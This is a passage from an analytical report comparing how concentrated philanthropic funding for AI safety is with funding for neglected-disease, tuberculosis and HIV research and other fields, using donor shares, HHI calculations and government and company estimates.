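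The result also depends on who counts as one donor. The NIH, the Department of Defense and other American agencies decide on grants separately, but their money comes from the same government. Together they gave $1,968 million, or 47 percent of all funding. Treating them as a single donor raises the HHI to between about 2,600 and 2,800 (our calculation). This is probably the better way to assess the risk of a sudden withdrawal, because one federal budget could cut every agency's funding at once. Counting the agencies separately makes more sense when assessing the risk of blind spots, because different staff judge the proposals.

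Funders spent some of this money on their own research, so outside researchers could not apply for it. The other 76 percent, about $3,176 million, passed from one organisation to another. Gates's share of this external funding is about 24 percent, higher than its share of the total. The NIH, which spent roughly $250 million in its own laboratories, has about half (our calculation). These shares count the Gates Medical Research Institute as a separate organisation. If it is counted as part of the foundation, Gates's share of external funding is lower, because scientists elsewhere cannot apply for the money set aside for the institute.

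### Concentration inside the field

The largest funder differs a good deal from one part of the field to another.

| Part of the field | $ million in 2023 | Largest funder | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1,269 | NIH | about two-thirds |
| Malaria | 690 | NIH | 29% |
| Product development partnerships | about 300 | Gates Foundation | almost half |
| Dengue | 113 | Companies, pooled | about 64% |
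| Parasitic worms and flukes | 94 | NIH | 44% |
| Histoplasmosis, a fungal infection | 3.8 | NIH | over 95% |
| Scabies | 1.6 | Medicines Development for Global Health | 82% |

All these shares are on the all-sources basis. We calculated the HIV and dengue shares, and the partnerships' total, from the changes since 2022 that Impact Global Health reports. The partnerships work on several of the diseases in the table, so their money also appears in other rows.

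Product development partnerships (PDPs) are non-profits that develop medicines, vaccines or tests with little commercial market. One PDP, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, worked with the drug company Sanofi on a single-dose cure for sleeping sickness. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered the cure in June 2026. In the late 1990s, doctors were still treating the disease with an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20, as Anderson (2026) recalls in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*.

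Gates provides a far larger share of the partnerships' money than the 19 percent it provides across the whole field. In 2023, it gave them about $145 million, over $100 million more than the next-largest funder, the British foreign ministry. Gates provided about nine-tenths of their philanthropic funding (our calculation). The money is also spread unevenly among the partnerships. Medicines for Malaria Venture received 22 percent of all PDP funding, and IAVI, which works mainly on HIV vaccines, received 20 percent.

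Gates is less dominant in tuberculosis research as a whole, but it has provided most of the recent growth in funding. The NIH has been the largest funder every year since the survey began, and Gates's roughly $220 million in 2023 was about 27 percent of the total (our calculation). Funding for tuberculosis vaccines rose by $59 million in 2023, or 62 percent, to a record $154 million. Most of the new money over the past two years has come from Gates and gone to its own Gates Medical Research Institute for late-stage trials of one vaccine, M72. Another 15 tuberculosis vaccine candidates are in development. Gates's share of all tuberculosis funding doesn't show how much of the growth comes from one foundation supporting one product.

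Between 2018 and 2023, tuberculosis vaccines' share of neglected-disease vaccine funding rose from 5 to 12 percent, while funding for vaccines against HIV, malaria and diarrhoeal diseases fell. Some of the decline followed successes, such as the approval of two malaria vaccines, and some followed failures, such as unsuccessful trials of HIV vaccines. The Gates Foundation has become more important in vaccine research partly because other funders left for reasons like these.

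Philanthropic donors, including Gates, provided only about a sixth of the $1,070 million that went to clinical development and follow-up studies in 2023 (our calculation), less than their 22 percent share of the field as a whole. Their share is low even though the American government concentrates on earlier work. *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns* (Edwards 2017) reports that 70 percent of US funding in 2016 went to basic and early-stage research and only 14 percent to later development. But even a small part of the NIH's budget pays for a lot of trials, and companies pay for many of the others.

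Malaria has the most balanced funding of the large diseases, with 29 percent from the NIH and 26 percent from Gates. Even so, the number of funders giving at least $10 million a year to malaria research fell from 15 in 2018 to 10 in 2023. Such a drop hardly changes the top donor's share, but it left malaria researchers with a third fewer places to ask for a large grant.

Research on some diseases depends almost entirely on a single funder. The NIH provided over 95 percent of the money for histoplasmosis research. Trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, lost its main source of research money when a European Commission project ended. That left only the NIH, which gave less than $0.2 million in 2022, and in 2023 nobody funded trachoma research. Research with a small budget can still have many funders. Ten organisations shared the $1.5 million cost of research on Buruli ulcer, a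 disfiguring skin infection.

### How the shares have changed

The G-FINDER team has worried about concentration for a long time. In December 2017, it warned that the US government and the Gates Foundation had provided two-thirds of all funding throughout the previous decade. The same sum for 2023 gives almost exactly the same result (our calculation, in $ million):

(1,968 + 775) ÷ 4,170 = 66%

The American share alone was 47 percent in both 2016 and 2023. WHO's *Distribution of R&D funding flows for neglected diseases*, which totals funding over a longer period, also suggests a stable pattern. Over that period, Gates gave 41 cents for every dollar from the NIH, compared with 42 cents in 2023.

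At the launch of the 2017 report, Jamie Bay Nishi, who headed a coalition of non-profits campaigning for global health research, did not accept that this was over-reliance. She said that the field could not afford a fall in American funding. Edwards reported that she preferred to see the United States as "setting the bar" for other governments. Her objection applies to any concentration figure. The two-donor share would fall if other governments gave more, but also if the United States gave less and nobody replaced the money.

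A steady share can also hide a decline, as the years since then have shown. American funding averaged more than $2.2 billion a year between 2018 and 2021, well above the 2023 figure. Other governments also cut back. The British foreign ministry reduced its funding from $140 million in 2020 to $42 million in 2023, and Germany's funding halved in two years. The two largest donors' share had not grown, but governments as a group were providing a record low 63 percent of the total.

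Gates's share of philanthropy has changed more. Its 83 percent share in 2023 was the highest since 2015, before Open Philanthropy existed. In 2020, Wellcome gave about $147 million and Open Philanthropy gave at least $27 million, while total philanthropic funding was just below its 2023 level. Gates therefore provided at most 81 percent that year, and probably closer to 77 percent if the smaller donors gave about as much as they do now (our calculation). Wellcome and Open Philanthropy have both given less every year since, and by 2023 Open Philanthropy's contribution had fallen by more than 90 percent.

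*Smart Decisions* attributes the latest increase partly to those declines, but they had almost no effect in 2023. Philanthropic donors other than Gates gave about $154 million in both 2022 and 2023, because increases from "la Caixa" and others made up for the cuts. Gates raised its funding by $125 million, which took its share from 81 to 83 percent (our calculation). The field's philanthropy became more concentrated because Gates gave more, and grantees had more philanthropic money available to them than in any year since 2008.

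In 2024, the latest year the survey covers, total funding fell by nearly $97 million, or about 2 percent, the third annual decline in a row, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026). Gates cut its grants to PDPs by nearly a quarter, while the British government raised its own by 55 percent, from $40 million to about $62 million. Gates had been giving PDPs more than three and a half times as much as Britain, but in 2024 it gave them less than twice as much (our calculation).

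The PDP cut is too small to change Gates's position in the field as a whole. If its 2023 funding had been about $36 million lower, with everything else unchanged, it would still have provided 83 percent of philanthropy (our calculation). Early figures for 2024 also pointed to a significant recovery in Open Philanthropy's funding, which would reduce Gates's share, but Open Philanthropy was starting from only about $3 million. The tuberculosis vaccine programme would raise Gates's share, and it involves far more money. When *Smart Decisions* came out in January 2025, Gates still had to pay about $711 million of its commitment to its research institute, nearly as much as it had given the whole field in 2023.

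## Other fields with large funders, and how to choose them

Comparing AI safety only with fields known for a dominant donor makes its funding look normally concentrated, even if such dominance is rare elsewhere. Coefficient supplied 72 percent of AI safety philanthropy in 2025, and Gates supplied 83 percent of the philanthropy for neglected diseases. But neglected-disease research comes to mind as a comparison partly because Gates dominates it. Nuclear security also comes to mind partly because of a large donor, the MacArthur Foundation, which was long its largest private funder.

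Suppose the largest donors in ten fields provide 8, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50, 70 and 80 percent of their field's funding. An eleventh field whose largest donor provides 72 percent would rank second, far above the other ten fields' median of 27.5 percent. But if people had heard only of the last three fields, because their donors are famous, 72 percent would look ordinary.

### Rules for choosing the fields

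A fair comparison needs rules that someone could apply without knowing how concentrated any of the fields are.

| Rule | Reason for it | AI safety's position |
|---|---|---|
| A published funding tracker | Impressions of who dominates a field are unreliable | Manifund's bulletin, partly based on guesses |
| A stated definition of the field | A narrow enough definition can make almost any donor dominant | No agreed definition |
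| Similar yearly size | One fortune can fill a small field but not a very large one | $566 million in 2025 |
| Similar age | A new field may have had time to attract only one large donor | Recorded grants since 2007 |
| Similar role for government | Philanthropy matters less where governments pay for most of the work | No common count of government money |

A field's size matters a great deal in these comparisons, because almost any smaller field with one rich donor would look concentrated next to climate philanthropy. Coefficient's $409 million for AI safety in 2025 would have been only 3 to 5 percent (our calculation) of philanthropic funding to limit climate change, which Coefficient put at $9 billion to $15 billion a year. Even a donor who gave climate work $5.4 billion, as much as the Gates Foundation awarded to all its causes in 2024, would supply only 36 to 60 percent of the total.

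How concentrated a field's funding looks depends on how narrowly the field is defined, and people can always choose a narrower definition. The NIH provides 44 percent of all neglected-disease funding but over 95 percent of the money for histoplasmosis. The result of comparing AI safety with histoplasmosis research would depend mostly on the decision to treat one fungal infection as a field.

Requiring a tracker biases the selection towards fields with a dominant donor, because trackers cost money and such a donor has more reason than most to pay for one. The Gates Foundation funds G-FINDER. Gilead Sciences, a drug company that sells HIV medicines and is one of the two largest philanthropic funders of HIV work, helped pay for the survey that measures its share, according to FCAA's *Philanthropic Support to Address HIV and AIDS in 2021* (2023). The Gates Foundation's *Treatment Action Group*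 (2026) records a $1.3 million grant to the organisation that tracks tuberculosis research funding. That grant is for advocacy, including for more diverse funding, which would reduce dependence on donors like Gates.

All three trackers have published warnings about dependence on a few donors, so their funding has not stopped them from raising the problem. The bias comes from which fields have a tracker. If a field has hundreds of small donors, perhaps none of them will pay to track its funding, and the field will be left out of the comparison.

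### HIV philanthropy

HIV philanthropy fits the rules fairly well. Funders Concerned About AIDS (FCAA), an association of grantmakers, tracks it regularly, and the field's yearly total is not much larger than AI safety's. It differs from AI safety most in the role of government. FCAA's *Philanthropy's Response to HIV and AIDS* estimates that public money typically pays for 98 percent of the global response to HIV.

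HIV philanthropy in 2000 is the closest match in age to AI safety today. Doctors had identified the first AIDS cases 19 years earlier, and AI safety had about 19 years of recorded grants by 2025. FCAA's *Celebrating the 20th edition of Philanthropic Support to Address HIV and AIDS* reports that the newly launched Gates Foundation accounted for 52 percent of HIV grantmaking in 2000. Coefficient's share in AI safety was 20 percentage points higher in 2025.

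The largest funders' share has moved a good deal since then.

| Year | Total, $ million | Largest funders | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 394.5 | Gates | 52% |
| 2004 | 345.7 | Gates | 34% |
| 2012 | about 468 | Gates | 47% |
| 2020 | 707 | Gilead and Gates together | 67% |
| 2021 | 692 | Gilead and Gates together | 66% |

We calculated the 2003 share and the 2012 total. The first three rows cover only American donors and the last two cover donors worldwide, so the table doesn't show a clean trend.

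The drop from 52 to 34 percent in a single year is a warning about all such figures. Mehta, Ryan and colleagues (2006), in *U.S. Philanthropic Commitments for HIV/AIDS 2004*, report that donors other than Gates gave $226.6 million in 2004, which was $38.4 million more than the year before. The Gates share for 2003 follows from that (our calculation, in $ million):

Other donors in 2003: 226.6 − 38.4 = 188.2

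Gates in 2003: 394.5 − 188.2 = 206.3, or 52%

Gates's commitments fell from $206 million to $119 million because the foundation had made several multi-year HIV commitments in 2003, and FCAA counted them in full that year. Coefficient's public grant lists also count multi-year commitments in full in the year they are made, and its AI commitments more than doubled in 2025. Coefficient's 72 percent share could therefore be well above or below its average over several years.

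HIV philanthropy in 2004 was also much less concentrated below the top donor than AI safety is now. The second-largest funder, the Bristol-Myers Squibb Foundation, gave $29 million, which brought the top two funders' share to 43 percent. The HHI was about 1,400, the same as if seven donors had given equal amounts, compared with fewer than two in AI safety in 2025. The ten largest HIV funders together supplied 72 percent of the money (our calculations), the same share that Coefficient alone supplied in AI safety.

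Four of those ten were the charitable arms of drug companies: Bristol-Myers Squibb, Abbott, Merck and Pfizer. Together they gave $73 million, or 21 percent of the total. FCAA counts corporate giving as philanthropy, while G-FINDER puts company money in a separate total. Excluding the $90.6 million that all corporate grantmakers gave in 2004 would raise Gates's share of FCAA's total from 34 to 47 percent (our calculation: 119.1 ÷ 255.1).

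In 2012, Gates gave $220 million, or 47 percent of HIV giving by American philanthropy, according to Devex's *Top 10 philanthropic donors to global AIDS relief*. In 2020, Gilead overtook Gates and became the first new top funder in 20 years, according to FCAA's *Illusion of Steadiness Belies Worrisome Fluctuations in HIV-related Philanthropy* (2022). Together they gave 67 percent of HIV-related philanthropy that year. Gilead gave more than half of that, so Gates's share was below 34 percent. By our calculation, Gates gave at most $237 million, little more than in 2012.

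Gates has funded HIV work all along without any large cut in its giving, but its share shrank because a newer funder, Gilead, gave more. Gilead sells HIV medicines, so it has a commercial interest in the field. An HIV group that wants money from neither funder can seek only the remaining third of the total. If Gilead and Gates gave equal amounts in 2021, Gates supplied about half of the money that did not come from Gilead (our calculation: 33 ÷ 67 = 49%).

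### Stable totals and unstable donors

Total HIV philanthropy has varied less from year to year than individual donors' giving. The total rose by $49 million in 2019, to nearly $706 million. FCAA's *At Nearly $706 Million, 2019 Marked the Highest Level* (2021) attributes almost all of the rise to a single $100 million payment, without which the total would have fallen by about 8 percent (our calculation). The payment was not repeated in 2020, but Gilead gave $116 million more that year because of the timing of its grants, so the total barely changed.

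Channing Wickham, who chaired FCAA's board, called the concentration "an enormous concern for the stability of HIV-related philanthropy" and warned that a shift by one of the top funders could devastate the field. Gilead's giving fell by $43 million in 2021, as FCAA had expected, but a $31 million increase from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation offset most of the fall. The increase came from two large grants out of one donor-advised fund, an account whose owner recommends where the money goes. FCAA doubted that giving on that scale would continue.

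Large donors twice offset changes in each other's giving by chance. That is weak protection, but it is at least possible in a field with several large donors. In AI safety, the other funders on Manifund's list together gave $157 million in 2025. If Coefficient had halved its giving, they would have had to more than double theirs to make up for it.

### The top twenty funders and the regranting gap

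In 2021, HIV philanthropy came to $692 million from 187 funders. The top two were Gilead and Gates, with 66 percent, as FCAA's *New Report Shows Philanthropic Support for HIV Raises Red Flags* (2023) announced. It called this reliance "likely unsustainable". The top twenty gave $659 million, which FCAA reports as 92 percent. But the division gives a different answer (our calculation, in $ million):

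659 ÷ 692 = 95%

For $659 million to be 92 percent, the total must be about $716 million, or $24 million more than the published one:

659 ÷ 0.92 = 716

716 − 692 = 24

Because the 92 percent is a rounded figure, the gap could be anything from about $20 million to $28 million.

Regranting probably explains the gap for 2021. FCAA's total excludes regranting between the funders it tracks. FCAA's *Philanthropy's Response to HIV and AIDS* (2025) reports that the amount excluded was $28.1 million for 2023, and FCAA gives $34.3 million for 2024, both close to the 2021 gap. FCAA also notes that a chart from which it removed regranting may differ slightly from its list of top grantmakers, which suggests that the list still includes regranting. If it does, the 92 percent is a share of the total before regranting was subtracted, and the $692 million is the total afterward. The later figures make this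 plausible but don't confirm it for 2021.

The effect on concentration is small. The top twenty funders' true share is 92 percent if all of the $24 million is subtracted from their giving, and 95 percent if none of it is. The share of the top two, Gilead and Gates, could be 68 percent instead of 66 if they were passing on none of the other funders' money (our calculations).

The number of funders FCAA finds has almost no effect on the total. It counted 323 funders in 2020 and 187 in 2021. Inside Philanthropy's *As Funding Dwindles, HIV and AIDS Remain as Much an Issue* reports that FCAA had data from 767 for 2022. Total giving still fell by 6 percent that year, so the hundreds of extra funders must have been very small. This supports the view that counting the many small AI safety funders missing from Manifund's bulletin would not reduce Coefficient's share much.

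A few large omissions could matter more. FCAA leaves out gifts to the Global Fund, the main international fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Gates contributes to the fund, so counting the HIV part of those gifts would probably raise Gates's share. FCAA and Manifund's bulletin both leave out donations from private individuals.

HIV philanthropy totaled $719 million from 604 funders in 2024, just below the record $722 million in 2023, according to the overview of FCAA's *Philanthropy's Response to HIV and AIDS*, published in February 2026. The overview gives no share for the largest one or two funders, so we can't tell from it whether Gilead and Gates still provide two-thirds of the money. Even if they do, their share of all HIV funding is only a little over 1 percent, because philanthropy makes up 2 percent of the total (our calculation: 66% × 2%). Governments' decisions matter far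 more. Donor governments cut nearly three times as much in one year as all philanthropists give, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Drops by $2.1 Billion in 2025*.

### Tuberculosis research

Philanthropists gave $284 million to tuberculosis research in 2023, half of what they gave to AI safety in 2025. The Treatment Action Group (TAG), an activist think tank in New York, surveys the field every year and names nearly all the largest funders, including most of the companies. Its 2023 figures are in *Tuberculosis Research Funding Trends, 2005–2023* (Tomlinson, 2024).

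| Funder | $ million in 2023 | Share of philanthropy | Share of all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 412 | | 34% |
| Gates Foundation | 230 | 81% | 19% |
| Wellcome | 23 | 8% | 2% |
| Open Philanthropy | 20 | 7% | 2% |
| 26 other philanthropies | 10 | 4% | 1% |
| Other governments, companies and international bodies | 506 | | 42% |

We calculated the shares of philanthropy and most of the shares of all sources. On the philanthropic basis, the HHI is about 6,700, between AI safety's 5,400 and the 7,100 for neglected diseases as a whole:

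81.0² + 8.2² + 7.2² ≈ 6,561 + 67 + 52 = 6,680

If we count all funding sources, it is only about 1,600, because the NIH gives more than Gates and dozens of other public agencies also contribute. It rises to about 2,000 if we count the three American agencies among the twenty largest funders as one donor (our calculations).

TAG's figures also show how much the definition of a field affects a donor's share. G-FINDER counts about $220 million from Gates for tuberculosis research in 2023, and TAG counts $230 million. Yet Gates's share is 27 percent in G-FINDER and only 19 percent in TAG, because TAG's total for the field is about $400 million larger. TAG includes $130 million for operational research and epidemiology and $87 million for research infrastructure. If G-FINDER left all of that out, those two categories would explain a little over half of the difference (our calculation). AI safety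 has no agreed boundaries, so a difference of eight percentage points between two careful estimates of a donor's share would not be surprising.

In 2023, the number of philanthropies supporting tuberculosis research rose from 25 to 29, and their total giving rose by $92 million. Gates gave $76 million more, Open Philanthropy gave $19 million more, and Wellcome gave $3 million less. By our calculation, these three changes account for the whole increase, so the other philanthropies combined gave no more than before, even though there were more of them.

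Even the second- and third-largest donors sent much of their money to Gates. Open Philanthropy gave the Gates Foundation $18 million for trials of a tuberculosis vaccine called MTBVAC, the first part of a promised $40 million. Wellcome gave $14 million to the Gates Medical Research Institute. Add those gifts to Gates's own spending, and about 92 percent of philanthropic money for tuberculosis research either came from Gates or went to work led by Gates or its institute (our calculation):

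(230 + 18 + 14) ÷ 284 = 92%

If TAG also counted Open Philanthropy's $18 million in Gates's $230 million, the result is still 92 percent, because correcting the double count subtracts $18 million from both the numerator and the total.

Open Philanthropy's position in tuberculosis is the reverse of its position in AI safety, where the funder, now called Coefficient, is the dominant grantmaker and other donors bring it their money. The top-donor share of 81 percent understates Gates's influence over how philanthropic money for tuberculosis is spent, although Wellcome and Open Philanthropy did choose which projects to support.

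Vaccine research shows this most clearly. Philanthropists provided 51 percent of its funding in 2023, overtaking governments as its largest source. Gates provided 72 percent of the philanthropic money, about $84 million. The gifts from Open Philanthropy and Wellcome account for nearly all the rest (our calculation). Almost all the philanthropic money available to vaccine developers was connected to Gates.

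Tomlinson objects to this partly because large donors can change their minds abruptly. She also argues, on democratic grounds, that billionaires and charitable endowments should not set a research agenda that belongs to the public. Mike Frick of TAG told the Stop TB Partnership that governments must match large gifts from a few philanthropies. TAG proposes that every country spend 0.15 percent of its research budget on tuberculosis, which only India and South Africa did in 2023.

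But Tomlinson also calls for celebrating the donors' pledges. Philanthropists stepped in when vaccine candidates reached large, late-stage trials, which cost far more than early research. In 2023, Gates and Wellcome together pledged $550 million for the final trial of one vaccine. The case against concentration is strongest if governments would otherwise have paid for such trials. Governments had plenty of opportunity to fund tuberculosis vaccines, but they gave less to vaccine research than philanthropists did, even though they gave more than two and a half times as much as philanthropists to tuberculosis research as a whole.

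### Farmed animal welfare

Coefficient Giving is also widely thought to be the world's largest funder of work against factory farming. People who know the field sometimes call it the predominant or only funder of farmed animal welfare, but they don't give a total for the field or a percentage. A predominant funder might provide 55 percent of the money, in which case the HHI could be little more than 3,000, whereas a sole funder would make it 10,000. Without a figure, nobody can tell whether farmed animal welfare is more or less concentrated than AI safety.

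Farmed animal welfare would be a poor test even with a good figure. It comes up in discussions of concentrated funding because it has a dominant funder, and choosing it for that reason is the selection error that the rules are meant to prevent. That funder, Coefficient, is also the dominant funder of AI safety. A grantmaker that looks for causes other donors neglect and then gives a lot to them will tend to dominate those causes. The concentration in both fields may result from this one strategy, in which case it would be evidence of how Coefficient chooses causes and would show little about how concentrated philanthropic fields usually are.

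### Fields chosen for other reasons

A better list would start from funding trackers and include every field with funding roughly comparable to AI safety's, regardless of who its largest funders are. LGBTQ causes are a good candidate. American foundations gave them a record $251 million in 2021, according to the nineteenth edition of a regular survey, Funders for LGBTQ Issues' *2021 Resource Tracking Report* (2023). That is a little under half of AI safety's total for 2025.

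Giving rose by a further $6.9 million in 2022. *Funders for LGBTQ Issues' Latest Grantmaking Report* describes the field as "extremely top-heavy", which could mean that ten foundations give most of the money in about equal shares or that one foundation gives most of it. To match Coefficient's share of AI safety funding, the largest donor would have had to give about $186 million of the field's $258 million (our calculation).

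The five largest institutional donors cut their giving by $20 million in total that year, but the field still grew. Everyone else must have given about $27 million more, so the five donors' combined share must have fallen by roughly 8 percentage points (our calculation). Smaller donors in AI safety could not have made up for a similar cut as easily. In 2025, a cut by Coefficient of the same size relative to the field would have been about $45 million, more than a quarter of what all the other funders on Manifund's list gave.

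Arts and culture is another field with a long-running survey and a stated definition, though it is far older than AI safety. Lawrence's *Foundation Grants to Arts and Culture, 2021* compares giving by the same group of large American foundations in two successive years. Their arts grants rose by 5 percent, the same as their giving overall. This hints that many foundations fund the arts and no single one drives the total, though the two rates could match by coincidence. In tuberculosis research, by contrast, philanthropic funding rose by 47 percent in a year, mainly because of Gates.

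Climate philanthropy is much larger than AI safety, so it isn't a close match, but it provides firmer evidence because we can set an upper limit on its top donor's share. To match the 72 percent share of AI safety's top donor, a climate donor would need to give $6.5 billion to $10.8 billion a year, more than the Gates Foundation awards to all its causes (our calculation). AI safety is therefore more concentrated than at least one large field chosen without regard to whether it had a dominant donor. Comparing it with mid-sized fields such as human rights or peace and security would require top-donor shares measured in the same way.

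### Three fields with one foundation in common

The most reliable figures are for neglected-disease research, tuberculosis research and HIV philanthropy, and Gates is one of the two largest philanthropic funders in each. These three cases are not independent, because G-FINDER includes tuberculosis and HIV research. A Gates grant for a tuberculosis vaccine appears in both G-FINDER and TAG's survey, and a grant for HIV research can appear in both G-FINDER and FCAA's survey.

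The G-FINDER and TAG surveys overlap heavily in the Gates funding they count. By G-FINDER's count, tuberculosis accounted for about 28 percent of Gates's neglected-disease funding in 2023. That year, Gates's total funding for neglected diseases rose by $125 million, and TAG recorded a $76 million rise in its funding for tuberculosis research. The definitions differ, but about three-fifths of the increase in G-FINDER may be the same money as the increase in TAG (our calculation). Gates's growing importance in both surveys therefore largely reflects the same decision to pay for late-stage vaccine trials.

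Tuberculosis research therefore adds little to the evidence from neglected diseases, because Gates's shares of philanthropic funding in the two fields, 81 and 83 percent, are nearly measurements of the same thing. HIV philanthropy is more informative, because FCAA also counts prevention, treatment and advocacy, and because Gilead gives on the same scale as Gates. Gates provides about a third or less of philanthropic funding for HIV, which shows that a very rich donor can stay in a field for decades without dominating it if another donor gives as much.

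## Putting the fields on the same basis

If we count only philanthropy, AI safety funding in 2025 was less concentrated than funding for neglected-disease research and more concentrated than funding for HIV. The order changes when we include government and company money, because the NIH gives neglected-disease researchers more than Gates does, and AI safety has no known government funder on that scale. Table cells are empty where the data don't allow a figure. We calculated most of the shares and indices ourselves.

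| Field and year | Basis | $ million counted | Top-donor share | Top-two share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected-disease research, 2023 | Philanthropic | 929 | Gates, 83% | 95% | 7,100 |
| Tuberculosis research, 2023 | Philanthropic | 284 | Gates, 81% | 89% | 6,700 |
| AI safety, 2025 | Philanthropic | 566 | Coefficient, 72% | 83% | 5,400 |
| AI safety, 2026 forecast | Philanthropic | 1,852 | Coefficient, 54% | 67% | 3,300 |
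| HIV, 2020 | Philanthropic | 707 | Gilead, 40% | 70% | 2,600 |
| HIV, 2021 | Philanthropic | 692 | Gilead, about 35% | 66% | |
| HIV, 2004, American donors | Philanthropic | 346 | Gates, 34% | 43% | 1,400 |
| LGBTQ causes, 2022, American foundations | Philanthropic | 258 | | | |
| Climate | Philanthropic | 9,000–15,000 | | | |
| Farmed animal welfare | Philanthropic | | | | |
| AI safety, 2025 | External-funding | at least 573 | Coefficient, at most 71% | at most 82% | |
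| Neglected-disease research, 2023 | External-funding | 3,176 | NIH, 50% | 74% | 3,100 |
| Neglected-disease research, 2023 | All-sources | 4,170 | NIH, 44% | 62% | 2,300–2,500 |
| Tuberculosis research, 2023 | All-sources | 1,201 | NIH, 34% | 53% | 1,600 |
| HIV, 2024 | All-sources | 18,700 | US government, about 36% | | |
| AI safety, 2025 | All-sources | 900–2,100 | Coefficient, 20–45% | | |

The last row is a rough estimate, and on that basis a company could be a larger funder than Coefficient. The table omits the top-twenty share because Manifund has 2025 figures for only eight funders, so that share would automatically be 100 percent.

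The 2020 row for HIV is new. Straube (2022), in *Guess Who's the New No. 1 Philanthropic Funder of HIV Programs*, lists what the ten largest donors gave that year. Gilead gave $283 million, Gates $212 million, Wellcome $37 million and the drug company ViiV Healthcare $36 million. The HHI is therefore (our calculation):

40.0² + 30.0² + 5.2² + 5.1² + 13 for the next six donors ≈ 2,600

That is equivalent to about four equal donors. The amounts also make regranting look like a good explanation for the gaps in FCAA's figures for both 2020 and 2021. Gilead and Gates together gave $495 million, which is 70 percent of the published total, but FCAA reported 67 percent. The lower percentage implies a total of about $739 million, $32 million more than the published one. That difference is close to the $34.3 million FCAA subtracted for regranting in 2024.

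FCAA reports that Gilead gave $43 million less in 2021 than in 2020, which puts its 2021 giving at about $240 million, or 35 percent of the total. Gates gave only slightly less. These figures come from better records than Manifund's, since funders themselves submitted the lists that account for 92 percent of the money in FCAA's count.

### Testing the order on the philanthropic basis

Coefficient's share of AI safety philanthropy is eleven percentage points lower than Gates's share in neglected diseases. Correcting most of the known problems with the AI safety count would widen that gap. Including any donors Manifund has missed would lower Coefficient's share, and so would counting Good Ventures as the donor instead of Coefficient as the grantmaker.

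To reverse the order, the errors would have to run the other way. Coefficient's $409 million would be 83.4 percent of the total only if everyone else had given about half of what Manifund counts (our calculation, in $ million):

409 ÷ 0.834 = 490

490 − 409 = 81, compared with 157 in the bulletin

The entries for Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF, which total $105 million, are the least certain. To change the result, Manifund would have to be overstating them by almost three-quarters. An error of that size is unlikely, because a Longview team member wrote that Longview had directed "over" $60 million.

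Alternatively, Coefficient might have made AI grants that it hasn't published. Those grants would have had to bring its AI giving to about $790 million, nearly twice the figure in the bulletin and more than three-quarters of what it gave to all causes that year. Its own total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding was $351 million.

The neglected-disease figure has errors too. TAG recorded $18 million from Open Philanthropy to the Gates Foundation for a tuberculosis vaccine in 2023, but G-FINDER shows only about $3 million from Open Philanthropy for all neglected diseases. Correcting this would lower Gates's share to 81 percent if G-FINDER credited the $18 million to Gates, or to 82 percent if it missed the money altogether. Lowering the share to 72 percent would take another $143 million from other philanthropists, almost as much as G-FINDER recorded from all of them (our calculations).

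Timing matters more than any of these. G-FINDER and FCAA now both count payments, whereas Coefficient's lists count new commitments. A rough conversion assumes that Coefficient pays half of each year's AI commitments immediately and half the year after. With its own totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, the calculation is:

(168 + 351) ÷ 2 = 260

260 ÷ (260 + 157) = 62%

This leaves out grants from the general fund for catastrophic risks and assumes that the other funders' figures are already payments. It suggests that measuring AI safety the way the health trackers measure their fields would put it further below neglected diseases.

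The effect of how AI safety is defined is harder to test. Counting only technical research would exclude policy and training grants from both Coefficient and other funders, and the published totals don't show whose share would rise. Coefficient's share could exceed 83 percent if the other funders mainly support policy work. Settling this would require sorting every large funder's grants by type.

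It is less certain that AI safety funding is more concentrated than HIV philanthropy. By our calculation, if unlisted donors gave $457 million, Coefficient's share would fall to 40 percent, the same as Gilead's share of HIV philanthropy in 2020. The highest estimate of unlisted giving, taken from Coefficient's own comparison with climate philanthropy, puts Coefficient's share at 41 percent. If a fifth of Coefficient's AI money also came from donors other than Good Ventures, Good Ventures' own share would be about 33 percent, lower than Gilead's. This result depends on the highest estimate and a guess about the donors, but nobody can rule it out from public records.

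### Government and company money

Gates's 83 percent of philanthropy is only 18.6 percent of all the money for neglected-disease research. For Coefficient to have had an equally small share of AI safety in 2025, the whole field would have had to spend about $2.15 billion. Using the summer edition of the bulletin (our calculation, in $ million):

400 ÷ 0.186 = 2,150

2,150 − 554 = 1,596 from companies and governments

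The November edition gives $1,633 million, so the answer is about $1.6 billion either way.

Governments supplied only a small part of that, as far as the records show. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The British science ministry, DSIT (2025), allotted it £66 million (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound) for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million (about $80 million) for each of the following four years. The ministry also planned £184 million in 2025/26 for ARIA, an agency that backs high-risk research, but didn't specify how much of this was for AI safety. Even if all of it was, the two bodies' combined funding that year would have been only about $333 million (our calculation).

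No survey adds up what other governments spend. A total of $100 million would include the British institute's budget and almost nothing from the rest of the world. We use $300 million as a high figure, though a large classified programme could exceed it.

Companies are the bigger unknown. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be perhaps 250 to 400 people on a large airliner. Olson argues that companies invest far too little in safety, and the estimate may be low if it leaves out engineers who do safety work as part of another job.

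The cost per person is a guess as well. AI researchers' salaries are high, and their experiments can use a lot of computing power. The three cases below assume between $1 million and $3 million a year per person, including computing. We calculated all the figures, which are in $ million.

| Case | Company safety staff | Companies | Governments | Philanthropy | Total | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
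| Low | 250 people at $1 million | 250 | 100 | 566 | 916 | 45% |
| Middle | 350 people at $1.5 million | 525 | 200 | 566 | 1,291 | 32% |
| High | 400 people at $3 million | 1,200 | 300 | 566 | 2,066 | 20% |

Coefficient's share is at least as large as Gates's in all three cases, but in the high case the difference is too small to mean anything. If governments spent $100 million, companies would have had to spend about $1.5 billion for Coefficient's share to fall to Gates's. That would pay for roughly 1,500 people at $1 million each or 500 at $3 million.

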